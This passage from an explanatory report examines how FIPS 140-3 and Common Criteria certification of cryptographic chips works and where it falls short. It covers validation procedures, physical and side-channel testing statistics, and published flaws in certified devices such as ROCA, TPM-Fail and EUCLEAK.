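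For example, Intel's FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module joined the queue on June 7, 2025 and waited 250 days for review, according to sec-certs. The review took 50 days. The laboratory then took 40 days to answer the reviewers' comments, the CMVP processed the answers in one day, and the module reached the final stage on May 14, 2026. Other modules go through several rounds of comments. At the end of November 2026, NIST was waiting for a laboratory's answers on STMicroelectronics's ST33 TPM and was reviewing Apple's Secure Key Store (NIST, 2026).

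If a laboratory does not respond within 90 days, the CMVP puts its module on hold, and after 180 days it drops the module from the queue. The CMVP may also drop a module whose review is still unfinished after two years. The vendor must then start again, and the laboratory must pay a new fee.

NIST also charges laboratories extra fees for poor submissions and assigns penalty points, up to five for a submission with a security flaw or deliberately false information. If a laboratory collects 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends that the accreditation body suspend it. These penalties give laboratories a reason to be thorough, but they only work for faults that are discovered.

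For an *interim validation*, such as the one held by the Thales Luna G7, the CMVP does less checking of its own and relies more on the laboratory's submission than it does for a full validation. An interim certificate lasts two years, compared with five for a full one.

### Changing a validated module

Any change made outside the official procedures invalidates the validation. A vendor who fixes even a harmless bug must return to a laboratory before the new version counts as validated. The amount of testing the laboratory must repeat depends on the change. The *regression tests* in the table below are repeated to check whether a change has broken something that used to work.

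| Change | Laboratory's work | Certificate number | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on security | Tests for the affected assertions | Same | Unchanged |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | Tests for the affected assertions and a short set of regression tests | Same | Unchanged |
| New enclosure only | Full tests of the enclosure's physical security | Same | Unchanged |
| Unchanged security block moved to another chip | Full set of regression tests on the manufactured chip | New | Taken from the old certificate |
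| Less than 30 percent of security features | Tests for the affected assertions and the full set of regression tests | New | New |
| Anything larger | Complete testing | New | New |

To apply the 30 percent rule, the laboratory separately calculates the share of the module's algorithms, security parameters, services, self-tests and security-related states that has changed. Each of the five shares must be below 30 percent. These shares do not reflect how important the changes are. If a module has ten services and the vendor rewrites the one that checks firmware signatures, the change counts as 10 percent, even though the whole chip depends on that service. As a safeguard, the laboratory must also identify which assertions the change affects and test those.

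The vulnerability procedure is meant to be quick. The vendor may change only what the fix requires and need not meet most guidance issued since the original validation. NIST then normally removes the vulnerable version from the certificate. A verifier who finds a chip's name on an active certificate must therefore check the firmware version too, because the chip may still be running the vulnerable one.

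The procedure for moving a security block to another chip is the best fit for a design like Caliptra. The laboratory must confirm that nothing relevant to security has changed in the block, and an entropy source inside it needs a new validation for each new chip. NIST requires only Level 1 physical security for the new chip, so an AI accelerator validated this way might have strong cryptography but no more physical protection than any other commercial chip.

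One certificate can also cover several hardware models. The laboratory must fully test at least one of them. If another model differs only in something like disk capacity, the laboratory can accept a parts list without handling the device. A different ROM image requires the complete set of regression tests if any security function depends on the ROM. At Level 2 and above, the laboratory must still examine physically different models for features such as tamper evidence. According to NIST, the security policy need not specify which models the laboratory fully tested, so a buyer may be unable to find out whether a particular model was one of them.

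### When someone finds a flaw

Anyone, including a competitor or an academic, can challenge a validation. The challenger must write a signed request that names the certificate, gives the technical details and identifies the assertion that the module violates. The CMVP forwards the request to the laboratory that tested the module, and the laboratory may consult the vendor. The laboratory then gives its opinion on whether the challenge has merit, and the CMVP decides whether it agrees.

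The laboratory knows the module best, but it is also being asked whether it made a mistake, possibly one that would lead to penalty points. The CMVP's own review is the only check on that conflict of interest. The need to cite an assertion is also a limitation, because researchers who extract a key by a method that the standard does not cover at the module's level have found a serious weakness but not necessarily a violation.

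If the CMVP confirms a flaw, it can revoke the validation, add a caveat to the certificate or leave it unchanged. It may also alert the body that accredits the laboratory. During and after validation, vendors must monitor NIST's public vulnerability database and address any vulnerabilities that affect the module's security. The CMVP can revoke the certificates of vendors that don't.

When a vendor or laboratory reports a problem and proposes a date for correcting it, the CMVP may leave the certificate active in the meantime rather than revoke it immediately, depending on the problem's severity. A certificate can therefore be active while the vendor, the laboratory and the CMVP all know of a flaw. Leaving the certificate active encourages vendors to report problems and spares agencies from replacing equipment over a minor fault.

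### Expiry and the end of FIPS 140-2

A revoked certificate can no longer serve as proof of compliance, but agencies may keep using a module whose certificate is *historical* if they judge the risk acceptable. Certificates become historical when they expire, when the module contains another module whose certificate has become historical, or when NIST retires an algorithm. For example, NIST retired the Triple-DES cipher for encryption on January 1, 2024, and the certificates of FIPS 140-3 modules that still offered it in approved mode were due to become historical.

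The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical on September 21, 2026 (Ivezic, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, 2026). According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the CMVP accepted the first FIPS 140-3 submissions in September 2020 and stopped taking new FIPS 140-2 modules in April 2022. A FIPS 140-2 certificate issued in March 2022 would normally have run until March 2027, but the September 2026 end date cut it short. NIST still supports buying and using FIPS 140-2 modules for existing systems.

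A chip does not become weaker when its certificate is moved to the historical list. A verifier who finds a historical certificate should find out why it was moved, because a retired standard, a retired algorithm and routine expiry after five years have very different implications for the device's security.

### Automating the process

NIST (2025) calls the current process "heavily manual" and out of step with the speed of technology. It aims to fix this with the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Project (ACMVP). NIST (2024) set the goal of a suite of automated tools that organisations could use to test their products against FIPS 140-3 and report the results directly. The final version of the project's September 2024 status report was not published until March 2026.

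One group in the project, led by Yi Mao of atsec and Shawn Geddis of Katalyst, sorted the tests by the kind of evidence they need. According to NIST, the group also defined a machine-readable format for results, recommended methods for functional tests, and built filters that limit a report to the requirements relevant to a given module. Software can then check whether a report is complete and whether its references match, but not whether a vendor's documents are true. These checks should leave reviewers more time for technical questions.

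The project excludes physical tests, though NIST may add them later. Vendors of software libraries stand to gain the most because their products don't need such tests. A person still has to test a hardware root of trust physically, for instance by trying to peel off a tamper-resistant sticker without leaving a trace.

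## What physical and side-channel testing can show

Unlike most FIPS 140-3 tests, physical testing requires the tester to try to defeat the module, for example by attacking a seal with a knife and a heat gun. It is the part of a validation that most resembles an attack by someone who has the chip on a bench. The value of a pass depends on the tester's tools and time, and on what counts as success.

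### Cases, coatings and seals

At Level 2, the tester shines a strong light on the module's covering to see whether the parts inside are visible, and then tries to get in without leaving marks. Heat softens many adhesives, and cold makes some of them brittle enough to come away cleanly. The module passes if every attempt fails or leaves visible damage, so a module that is easy to open can still pass.

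At Level 3, the tester also checks the module's resistance to tampering by trying to pry, cut or drill through the enclosure or coating, and to push a probe through any ventilation holes. If the module has a removable cover, the tester opens it and checks that the module erased its secrets. At Level 4, the tester looks for a way past the sensors in the envelope around the module.

The example tools in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* suggest what kind of attacker this testing represents. They include utility knives, jeweller's screwdrivers, dental picks, a small rotary drill, a razor saw, chisels, a hammer, spray coolant and a magnifying glass. For measurements, NIST adds a multimeter, a variable power supply, an oscilloscope and a temperature chamber. Each laboratory chooses its own equipment, so some may go further, but the list has no electron microscope, laser or probing station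 for touching individual wires on a chip, all of which are ordinary equipment in chip failure-analysis laboratories. A Level 3 pass is good evidence that a module resists someone with workshop tools and a few hours, but weak evidence that it resists someone who can dissolve the package in acid, thin the silicon and read signals from the back.

The number of samples also matters. Suppose that a technique removes a seal cleanly one time in ten. A tester who tries it on five seals will see it fail every time with a probability of

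$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

The module would then probably pass, although an attacker with a few dozen spare units could practise the technique until it worked reliably, and a company that owns thousands of AI chips can afford to ruin that many.

Testers must do almost all of this work in person. A certificate may still rely partly on older tests, because NIST added guidance in September 2025 on reusing physical test evidence.

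### Heat, cold and voltage

When a chip is too hot, too cold or short of power, signals inside it can arrive late, so a comparison that should reject a bad signature may accept it.

At Level 3, a vendor can choose between environmental failure protection, which relies on features such as sensors, and environmental failure testing, which doesn't require such features. Level 4 requires environmental failure protection. With either option, the laboratory takes the module past its operating limits to check that the sensors respond or that the module stays secure without them. FIPS 140-2 set the temperature range for this testing at −100 to +200 degrees Celsius.

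A sensor keeps working in the field, including under combinations of heat and voltage that nobody tried in the laboratory. Environmental failure testing, by contrast, shows only how particular samples behaved under particular conditions. These environmental tests are the only kind of physical test that NIST lets a laboratory carry out remotely.

Neither option provides much evidence about resistance to fault injection, and FIPS 140-3 requires defences against it only at Level 4. A sensor that samples the supply voltage once every microsecond has about a 2 percent chance of taking a sample during a 20-nanosecond pulse, so it would miss most pulses that short.

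In the manual, "operational fault induction" is a test of error handling. The laboratory provokes an error to check that the module enters its error state, and may use an emulator or a simulator if it cannot provoke the error in the real module. A module can pass this test without any resistance to a deliberate glitch.

### How a laboratory looks for side channels

An attacker may be able to learn a module's secrets without opening the chip, by measuring its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. ISO/IEC 17825 is the international standard for testing whether a module leaks secrets in these ways. The current edition, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), applies to Levels 3 and 4. The laboratory treats the module as a closed box, sending it commands through its normal interfaces and measuring it from outside.

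The first test measures how long an operation takes with several keys and one fixed message, then with several messages and one fixed key. The module fails if the time depends on either the key or the message. The laboratory must compare the spread of the times as well as their averages, since a leak can show up in only one of them. The TPM-Fail attack recovered a signing key from a certified TPM using timing alone.

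The tester then looks for secrets that can be read from the shape of a measurement. A simple implementation of RSA, a common signature algorithm, squares a number for each bit of the private key in turn and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. If squaring and multiplying produce different power patterns, one recording (a *trace*) can reveal the whole key. The tester uses software to find the repeating patterns, and the module fails only if they lead to the secret.

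Most leaks are too faint to see in one trace, so the last test uses statistics. The laboratory records many traces in two sets, for instance one with a fixed secret and one with random secrets. At each instant of the operation it compares the two sets using Welch's statistic,

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

where $m$ is the average measurement in a set, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of traces. If $t$ is beyond a threshold in either direction, usually 4.5, the laboratory concludes that the power use depends on the secret, and the module fails. When there is no real difference, $t$ goes beyond 4.5 at a given instant only about seven times in a million.

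### The verdict depends on the number of traces

Suppose a chip leaks slightly, so that the averages differ by 0.05 while the variance in both sets is 1. With 10,000 traces per set,

$$t = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{10{,}000} + \dfrac{1}{10{,}000}}} \approx 3.5,$$

and the chip passes. With 20,000 traces per set, $t$ is 5.0 and the chip fails. More generally, $t$ grows with the square root of the number of traces, so any constant leak will eventually cross the threshold.

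The first edition, by ISO/IEC (2016), set separate pass and fail criteria for Levels 3 and 4. It called for 10,000 traces at Level 3 and 100,000 at Level 4, counting both sets together, according to Saarinen, in *WiP*, a work-in-progress paper by a cryptographer at the company PQShield. The same chip would have had these results:

| Traces per set | Expected value of $t$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
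| 5,000 (Level 3 in the 2016 edition) | 2.5 | Pass |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | Pass |
| 20,000 | 5.0 | Fail |
| 50,000 (Level 4 in the 2016 edition) | 7.9 | Fail |

Noise moves the measured $t$ up or down by about 1, so a chip with an expected $t$ of 5.0 would still pass about three times in ten.

A laboratory tests for leaks with a limited number of traces, but an attacker who holds the chip has no such limit. A chip that signs a thousand messages per second can supply more than 80 million traces in a day. A pass therefore means that the laboratory saw no leak in the traces it collected. A fail does not prove that a practical attack exists, because the laboratory can fail a chip without recovering its key.

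Two of the rules favour the module. It passes on a side channel if the laboratory gives an accepted reason why it cannot measure that channel. It also passes if its limit on repeated operations stops the test. The second rule makes sense when an attacker would face the same limit, but not when the attacker can get around it, say by resetting the chip.

### Criticism and the 2024 edition

The laboratory applies the test to each of the many instants in a power trace. With 100,000 independent instants and a false alarm rate of seven in a million, a chip that does not leak would have about an even chance of failing. Neighbouring instants resemble each other, so the real chance is lower. The 2016 edition did not correct for this, which made its stated confidence levels inaccurate. Saarinen cites Carolyn Whitnall and Elisabeth Oswald's 2019 paper *A critical analysis of ISO 17825* on this point.

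A working draft from 2021 approached the matter from the other end. It first set the size of leak that the test should detect, measured as the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation: 0.04 for Level 3 and 0.01 for Level 4. The laboratory would then calculate the number of traces and the threshold from the error rates it was willing to accept, with a correction for the number of comparisons. As an illustration, take a threshold of 4.5 and a 5 percent chance of missing a leak of size $d$. The number of traces per set is

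$$n = \frac{2\,(4.5 + 1.645)^2}{d^2},$$

which gives about 47,000 for Level 3 and 755,000 for Level 4. That is roughly nine and fifteen times as many as under the 2016 rules, and the leaky chip in the example would very probably fail at both levels. The published 2024 edition also has laboratories calculate how many traces they need.

This is a real improvement, but better statistics can't find a leak that the test does not look for. The required tests cover *first-order* leakage, which is visible at a single instant. Many chips defend against it by *masking*, which splits each secret into random parts. Write a secret bit $s$ as +1 or −1, pick a random $r$ that is also +1 or −1, and let the chip handle only

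$$A = r, \qquad B = r \cdot s.$$

Masking can split a secret bit $s$, written as $\pm 1$, into two random values $A$ and $B$, also $\pm 1$, which the chip processes at different instants. Both $A$ and $B$ average zero whatever $s$ is, so comparing average measurements at either instant reveals nothing about $s$. But $A \cdot B = s$, so an attacker who multiplies measurements from the two instants can recover the bit given enough traces. A masked chip can pass the required tests and still be vulnerable to this attack.

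Saarinen gives the example of SABER, a post-quantum algorithm (one meant to withstand quantum computers). Researchers had used a t-test to check a protected implementation of SABER, and others later attacked that implementation with a neural network trained to recognise its emissions. The t-test was the same kind of test as an ISO/IEC 17825 evaluation, though not a formal one.

Post-quantum algorithms also make the test harder to set up. The obvious experiment compares traces from one fixed key pair with traces from many random ones. But changing the private key also changes the public key, and the private keys of these algorithms contain public values. The test may then fail a module for leaking public information. Saarinen proposes using artificial key pairs that differ only in their secret part. Building these requires a detailed understanding of each algorithm, so the test is no longer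 the push-button procedure that ISO/IEC describes.

The new introduction to the 2024 edition puts the assurance the method can provide at "low to medium" and rules out a high level because the laboratory tests the chip as a closed box. ISO/IEC adds that the tests examine only cryptographic operations, so they would miss a key that leaks while it moves across the chip's internal wiring. Attackers with more resources may also succeed along a path that the laboratory tested and passed.

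### Why certificates leave side channels unrated

None of this applies to FIPS 140-3 validations yet. The CMVP can only apply side-channel tests it has approved, and the list of those tests belongs in SP 800-140F, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020), which replaces the corresponding annex of ISO/IEC 19790. But SP 800-140F does not yet define any requirements. Until it does, NIST tells vendors in its implementation guidance to treat side-channel defences as "mitigation of other attacks".

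The March 2020 text is still the only final edition. Kim Schaffer of NIST issued a draft revision (Schaffer, 2021), and the comment period closed that September. NIST said in January 2025 that it was still developing the document. None of the guidance changes NIST announced from January 2025 to November 20, 2026 concerns non-invasive security.

This is why the Level 3 certificates of the YubiHSM 2, the Thales Luna K7 and the Thales Luna G7 list non-invasive security as "N/A". All three also list "N/A" for mitigation of other attacks, the heading under which vendors can claim side-channel defences instead, so none of these validations covers such defences. Even if a vendor claimed them there, it would only have to describe them at Level 3, because laboratories test them only at Level 4.

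The main addition named in FIPS 140-3 therefore adds nothing to what laboratories test today. A buyer learns no more about side channels from a FIPS 140-3 certificate than from a FIPS 140-2 one. The products may well have good protection, but the buyer has to find the evidence elsewhere.

In a conference talk for the testing company Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) expected more demands for resistance to side channels and fault injection, especially at the higher security levels. Approval of ISO/IEC 17825 would not affect a module rated at Level 2 in this area, because the standard has no tests for that level. Nvidia's H100 has an overall rating of Level 2.

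### Attack potential under the Common Criteria

Common Criteria evaluators, by contrast, study the product's design, think of ways to break it and try the promising ones. For smart cards and similar chips, this includes probing, fault injection and side-channel attacks, and evaluators may get special samples that let them load their own software or use known keys. They then score the attack potential required for each successful attack, and the lowest score determines the result.

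Version 3.1 of the Common Criteria's evaluation methodology rates an attack by adding up points for five factors. The right-hand columns show the points for a hypothetical attack in which an expert with physical access to the chip spends two months extracting a key from its electromagnetic emissions.

| Factor | Range of points | Invented attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Two months | 7 |
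| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Restricted documents | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult access) | Unlimited access | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **20** |

A score from 20 to 24 means that the attack requires *high* attack potential. The chip would count as resistant to attackers with *moderate* potential, so it would meet AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5, the strictest requirement, under which every successful attack must score at least 25. Evaluators of smart cards use a variant of this scoring system with its own point values and separate scores for finding an attack and repeating it. Separate scores are useful because an attack that took a year to find may take only an afternoon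 to repeat on another chip.

The window of opportunity is the factor to check when the chip's owner is the suspected attacker. If the evaluator had assumed that access would be difficult, the hypothetical attack would score 30, and the same chip would pass AVA_VAN.5. That assumption may be fair for a thief trying to reach a server in a guarded building, but the company that runs the building has unlimited access, so the same attack by the company scores 20.

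Even when the evaluation assurance level is high, a reader also needs to check the vulnerability requirement. EAL4 includes only AVA_VAN.3, which covers attackers with enhanced-basic potential, two steps below the high potential covered by AVA_VAN.5. Vendors of smart-card chips often add AVA_VAN.5 to an EAL4 or EAL5 evaluation.

A buyer concerned about a skilled attacker with physical possession of the device learns considerably more from a Common Criteria certificate with AVA_VAN.5 than from a FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 3, provided that the security target includes physical attacks. The Common Criteria evaluators tried to extract the secrets with sophisticated equipment and some knowledge of the design, and estimated how much effort a successful attack would take. Saarinen makes a similar point about ISO/IEC 17825, whose pass or fail verdict does not measure the effort an attack requires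 and cannot replace a Common Criteria vulnerability analysis. FIPS 140-3 at Level 4 is harder to compare because it requires tamper response and defences against fault injection, but it too lacks an approved side-channel test.

The Common Criteria score still depends on the evaluators' imagination and skill, and the EUCLEAK attack extracted keys from Infineon chips that had passed such evaluations. A chip's score can also fall over time. If laboratories can now buy a tool that once had to be custom-built, the tool counts for 4 points instead of 7. A chip whose lowest-scoring known attack was rated 26 would then drop to 23 and no longer meet AVA_VAN.5.

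## Flaws found in certified devices

Researchers have repeatedly obtained private keys from devices with respected certificates. Few failures are more serious for attestation, which depends on the signing key staying secret. These failures have different causes, which call for different remedies. Sometimes a laboratory examines the faulty function with tests that cannot reveal the fault. A fault can also lie in code outside the certified boundary, result from a certification requirement, or be part of an approved algorithm that the device implements correctly.

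### Tested but missed: ROCA

Infineon, one of the three largest makers of security chips, supplied many of its chips with a software library whose RSA key generation had a flaw called ROCA. The 2017 paper on the flaw, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues), reports that devices with this library held FIPS 140-2 validations and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) supports the Common Criteria claim, having found the vulnerable library version in two German chip certificates, BSI-DSZ-CC-0758-2012 and BSI-DSZ-CC-0782-2012.

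An RSA key starts from two secret primes, $p$ and $q$, whose product $N$ is public. The key is safe only while nobody can work out $p$ from $N$. A device would normally try random numbers until it finds a prime, which is slow on a small chip. Infineon's library built its candidates from a formula instead, probably to save time:

$$p = k \cdot M + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

Here $M$ is a fixed, known number, the product of the first several primes, and only $k$ and $a$ are random.

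For example, if $M = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdot 7 = 210$, an ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by $M$. A prime built from the formula can leave only 12, because the remainders of the powers of 65537 repeat after 12 steps. In a real 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long and $M$ is 219 bits long, which leaves 37 bits for $k$. The exponent $a$ adds 62 bits, so the prime has 99 bits of randomness.

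The attacker does not need to try all $2^{99}$ possibilities, which would be infeasible. Don Coppersmith showed in the 1990s that someone who knows half the bits of one prime can compute the rest, and knowing the remainder of $p$ modulo $M$ is just as useful. The attacker can therefore guess $a$, calculate the remainder and use Coppersmith's algorithm to find $k$. There are still too many values of $a$ to try. Because $M$ is much longer than the algorithm needs, Nemec and colleagues replaced it with a smaller divisor of $M$, chosen so that the powers of 65537 repeat much sooner. In the small example, dropping the factor 7 cuts the 12 possible remainders to 4.

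The table gives their worst-case estimates. On average, an attack would take half as long.

| Key length in bits | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented computers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 | $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 | $1.3 \times 10^{9}$ years | Out of reach |

An attacker with a thousand cores could break a 2,048-bit key in under two months, using only the public key. (The 3,072-bit keys are harder to break than the 4,096-bit ones because the library used a different $M$ for different lengths.)

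Key generation is central to both kinds of evaluation. But the primes were real, the signatures were valid and the random number generator worked properly, so tests of these would have found nothing wrong. According to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon also gave certifiers the library only as compiled object files, without source code. Ansper (2017), in a presentation in Estonia shortly after the disclosure, said that certification confirms only that functions follow their specification, and that nobody knew of weaknesses in fast prime generation at the time. RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) similarly says that evaluators assess whether a vendor has implemented a method securely, and assume that the method itself is secure.

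This defence is only partly convincing. The formula resembles a published method by Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier. Their method uses a random value where Infineon used the constant 65537, and it does not have the same weakness. An evaluator who compared the two would have had a good reason to ask about the constant. Without access to the code, Nemec and colleagues noticed that the remainders of many keys were unevenly distributed, and their test for an individual key takes microseconds. A laboratory could have checked the distribution on a batch of keys from the chip.

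The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. Of the 41 laptop models they examined, 10 had a TPM that produced vulnerable keys. The flaw could also undermine attestation directly. The manufacturer permanently installs an *endorsement key* in each TPM to identify it, and an attacker who factored that key could make new keys outside the TPM and have remote systems accept them as the chip's own.

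CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the researchers' own page about the flaw, reports that Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates or guidance by the time the flaw was announced publicly. Many smart cards could not be repaired because the library was in read-only memory. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a blog article on certified products that failed, reports that Estonia suspended its national identity cards.

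The certificates did little to help trace affected products. In June 2017, a confidential memo to EU governments listed two vulnerable products from another vendor. Estonia's card used the same library on a different certified chip, and its government did not learn the card was affected until September. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Common Criteria schemes don't publish their reasons for ending a certificate, so outsiders can't tell whether any scheme withdrew a certificate because of ROCA.

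Certified smart cards had produced weak RSA keys before. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* reports 103 keys in Taiwan's citizen database that could be factored because they shared primes with one another. The card had a FIPS 140-2 validation at Level 2, and its chip had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, according to the project's website. CRoCS attributes the bad randomness to a manufacturing defect in some of the cards. Certification of the design could not have found a defect present in only some cards.

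### Tested but missed: TPM-Fail and Minerva

The ST33TPHF2ESPI, a TPM from STMicroelectronics, held a FIPS 140-2 validation at Level 2 and a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. In 2019, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues reported in *TPM-FAIL* that they had recovered its signing key by measuring how long it took to sign. They named one Common Criteria certificate as affected, ANSSI-CC-2018/41, but Janovsky and colleagues found six that matched the vulnerable firmware versions.

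The leak was in ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. To sign a message with hash $h$, the chip picks a fresh secret number $k$, called a *nonce*, derives a public value $r$ from it, and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r\,d) \bmod n$$

where $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who learns $k$ for just one signature can rearrange the equation and solve for $d$. Knowing a few bits of many nonces is also enough, although the calculation is harder.

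The STMicroelectronics chip skipped the zeros at the start of the nonce, so it signed faster when the nonce had more of them. The laptop counted roughly 87 million processor cycles while it waited for a signature, and each leading zero reduced that count by about 200,000. Moghimi and colleagues collected 40,000 signatures in 80 minutes and kept the 35 fastest, which they assumed had nonces with at least eight leading zeros. Eight bits from each of the 35 signatures gave them 280 bits, slightly more than the 256 bits of the private key, and they recovered the key.

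The chip's Common Criteria evaluation followed a profile that requires protection against timing attacks. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), an evaluator's account of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, points out that the detailed evaluation report remains confidential, so the public cannot find out what the laboratory measured. A test like the one in ISO/IEC 17825, which compares times across different keys and messages, could easily have missed the leak, because the chip picks a new random nonce for every signature and its average time would be the same for every key and message. Moghimi and colleagues instead used a key they knew, calculated the nonce behind each signature, and plotted signing time against nonce length, which made the relationship obvious.

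The researchers reported the flaw to STMicroelectronics on May 15, 2019, and confirmed on September 12 that an updated version resisted the attack. They concluded that the Common Criteria process needs to keep evolving, because this was the second time it had failed to provide the expected protection.

The paper's conclusion also goes further than its results by referring to a remote attack on a certified TPM. The remote attack, which took about five hours over a local network, was on a TPM that Intel implements in firmware. The attack on the certified STMicroelectronics chip used administrator rights on the computer containing it. The computer's owner would already have those rights, but an ordinary thief would find them hard to get.

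Minerva, a group of flaws that other researchers disclosed at about the same time, involved the same kind of leak. One affected product was the Athena IDProtect smart card, which had certificates under both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2. Janovsky and colleagues report that the flaw came from an Atmel cryptographic library that had its own certificate. The library had a secure set of functions and a fast set without protection against power analysis, and its security target described the difference. The card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. The library's certificate could therefore be accurate even though the card was insecure. Another 32 certificates refer directly to vulnerable versions of the library, but it is unclear how many of the certified products have the same flaw.

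### Tested but missed: EUCLEAK

EUCLEAK is hard for defenders of high-grade evaluation to explain. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab showed that Infineon's cryptographic library leaked ECDSA keys through electromagnetic radiation. The chips and the vulnerable code had been through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations since 2010, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips, according to a passage from Roche's paper quoted by a reader under Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024). Affected products included YubiKey 5 login keys with firmware older than 5.7 and YubiHSM 2 devices with firmware older than 2.4.0 (GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024)). The FIPS versions of both were also vulnerable, according to 808bits, which cites Yubico's advisory.

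The ECDSA equation requires the chip to compute $k^{-1}$, the inverse of the nonce. Infineon's library did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly until the remainder is zero. The number of divisions depends on the input. With a modulus of 101, inverting 100 takes two divisions and inverting 62 takes seven. An attacker who can follow the steps from the chip's electromagnetic radiation therefore learns something about the nonce. Roche needed only a few minutes of measurements near the chip, but the attack also required expensive equipment and custom software.

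A FIPS 140-2 validation could not have found this leak, because it included no side-channel tests. The Common Criteria evaluators were supposed to look for such leaks and may have had special samples. Roche had to work out Infineon's implementation by experimenting on an old programmable smart card with a similar chip. Lack of access therefore doesn't explain why the evaluators missed the flaw.

The number of evaluations offers a clue. If each had independently had even a 10 percent chance of finding the leak, the probability that all 80 would miss it is

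$$0.9^{80} \approx 0.0002.$$

Either each evaluation had far less than a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations were not independent. Both explanations are plausible. Laboratories evaluated the same library repeatedly, and they may have relied on earlier results or shared a belief that this part of the code was safe. Eighty such evaluations provide much less assurance than eighty separate attempts to break the library.

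During the TPM-Fail research in 2019, Moghimi and colleagues noticed that an Infineon TPM took varying amounts of time to sign with ECDSA. They looked for a connection with the nonce and reported that they found none they could exploit. It is not clear whether the variation came from the weakness that Roche later found.

SC Media reports that Roche began the disclosure on April 19, 2024, and that Infineon confirmed on July 26 that it had implemented and tested a patch. When NinjaLab published its findings, the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation as far as Roche knew, so buyers of Infineon's library could get the fix only in an uncertified version. Yubico had switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners could not update existing YubiKeys and had to replace them to get the fix. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025), which describes reproducing the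 attack at NCC Group, confirms that keys with the newer firmware are not vulnerable.

Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because the devices still protect against phishing, which is a much more common threat than an attacker with a laboratory and physical access to the YubiKey.

### Outside the boundary: U-Boot

U-Boot is an open-source bootloader that runs on home routers, smart cameras and the management chips in servers. *Unfit to Boot* (Ivanov, 2026), a July report for the firmware security company Binarly, describes six flaws in how U-Boot checks signed software. Four can crash a device, and the other two could let an attacker run code on it, according to The Hacker News' *Six New U-Boot Flaws Could Let Malicious Images Crash Devices*.

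Nobody has shown that these flaws break a particular FIPS-validated product. The connection with certification comes from *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, a post on the Unmitigated Risk blog by an adviser to Binarly who has assembled a database of FIPS 140-3 records. Several modules list U-Boot as part of their firmware or boot environment, and some use it to help verify firmware before it runs. Others depend on bootloaders and update software outside the cryptographic boundary. The adviser has a stake in the subject, but anyone can check the claim against the public security policies.

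The flaws were in ordinary file-handling code, not in the cryptography. U-Boot packs the parts of a software release into one file, called a FIT image. To verify it, U-Boot reads the file's structure, works out which bytes the signature covers, hashes them, checks the signature and selects what to run. Only the hashing and the signature check are cryptographic. The rest of the code processes a file an attacker may have written, and much of it runs before the file has been verified. Binarly's *Denial of service in U-Boot during FIT image signature verification* describes one case in which U-Boot used a size value from the file without checking it. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, the more serious flaws could corrupt memory and overwrite the address the program returns to.

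Another flaw in the same part of U-Boot involved the list in each FIT image of the parts that its signature covers. The signature did not cover the list itself, so an attacker could alter it, according to a patch description on the U-Boot mailing list's *[PATCH] FIT*. The signature check could then succeed without protecting everything that the vendor meant to sign.

A vulnerable U-Boot would pass a FIPS 140-3 laboratory's tests of the signature algorithm and the firmware check, because it accepts ordinary files with good signatures and rejects those with bad ones. To find the flaws, someone has to give the parser malformed files or read its code looking for ways to attack it. The laboratory has no reason to do either if U-Boot runs outside the cryptographic boundary. Even if U-Boot runs inside it, passing those tests shows very little about the parser.

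The scope of a Common Criteria evaluation can likewise exclude real dangers. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera that was evaluated on the assumption that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network. A buyer who installed the camera on an open network would be relying on protection that the evaluators probably never tested.

It is also hard to find out which certified products have the U-Boot flaws. The version label "CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03", an example from Unmitigated Risk, shows that the vendor modified U-Boot but not which release it started from, which features it enabled or which fixes it added later. Researchers had already reported flaws in the same code in 2020 and 2021 (Security Affairs' *Critical U-Boot Bugs Undermine Secure Boot on Millions of Devices*), and a vendor's copy may contain those too.

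The flaws vary in severity, and Binarly rated at least two of the crashes as medium, partly because triggering them requires physical access. The UAE Cyber Security Council told organisations to update U-Boot and the firmware of affected devices.

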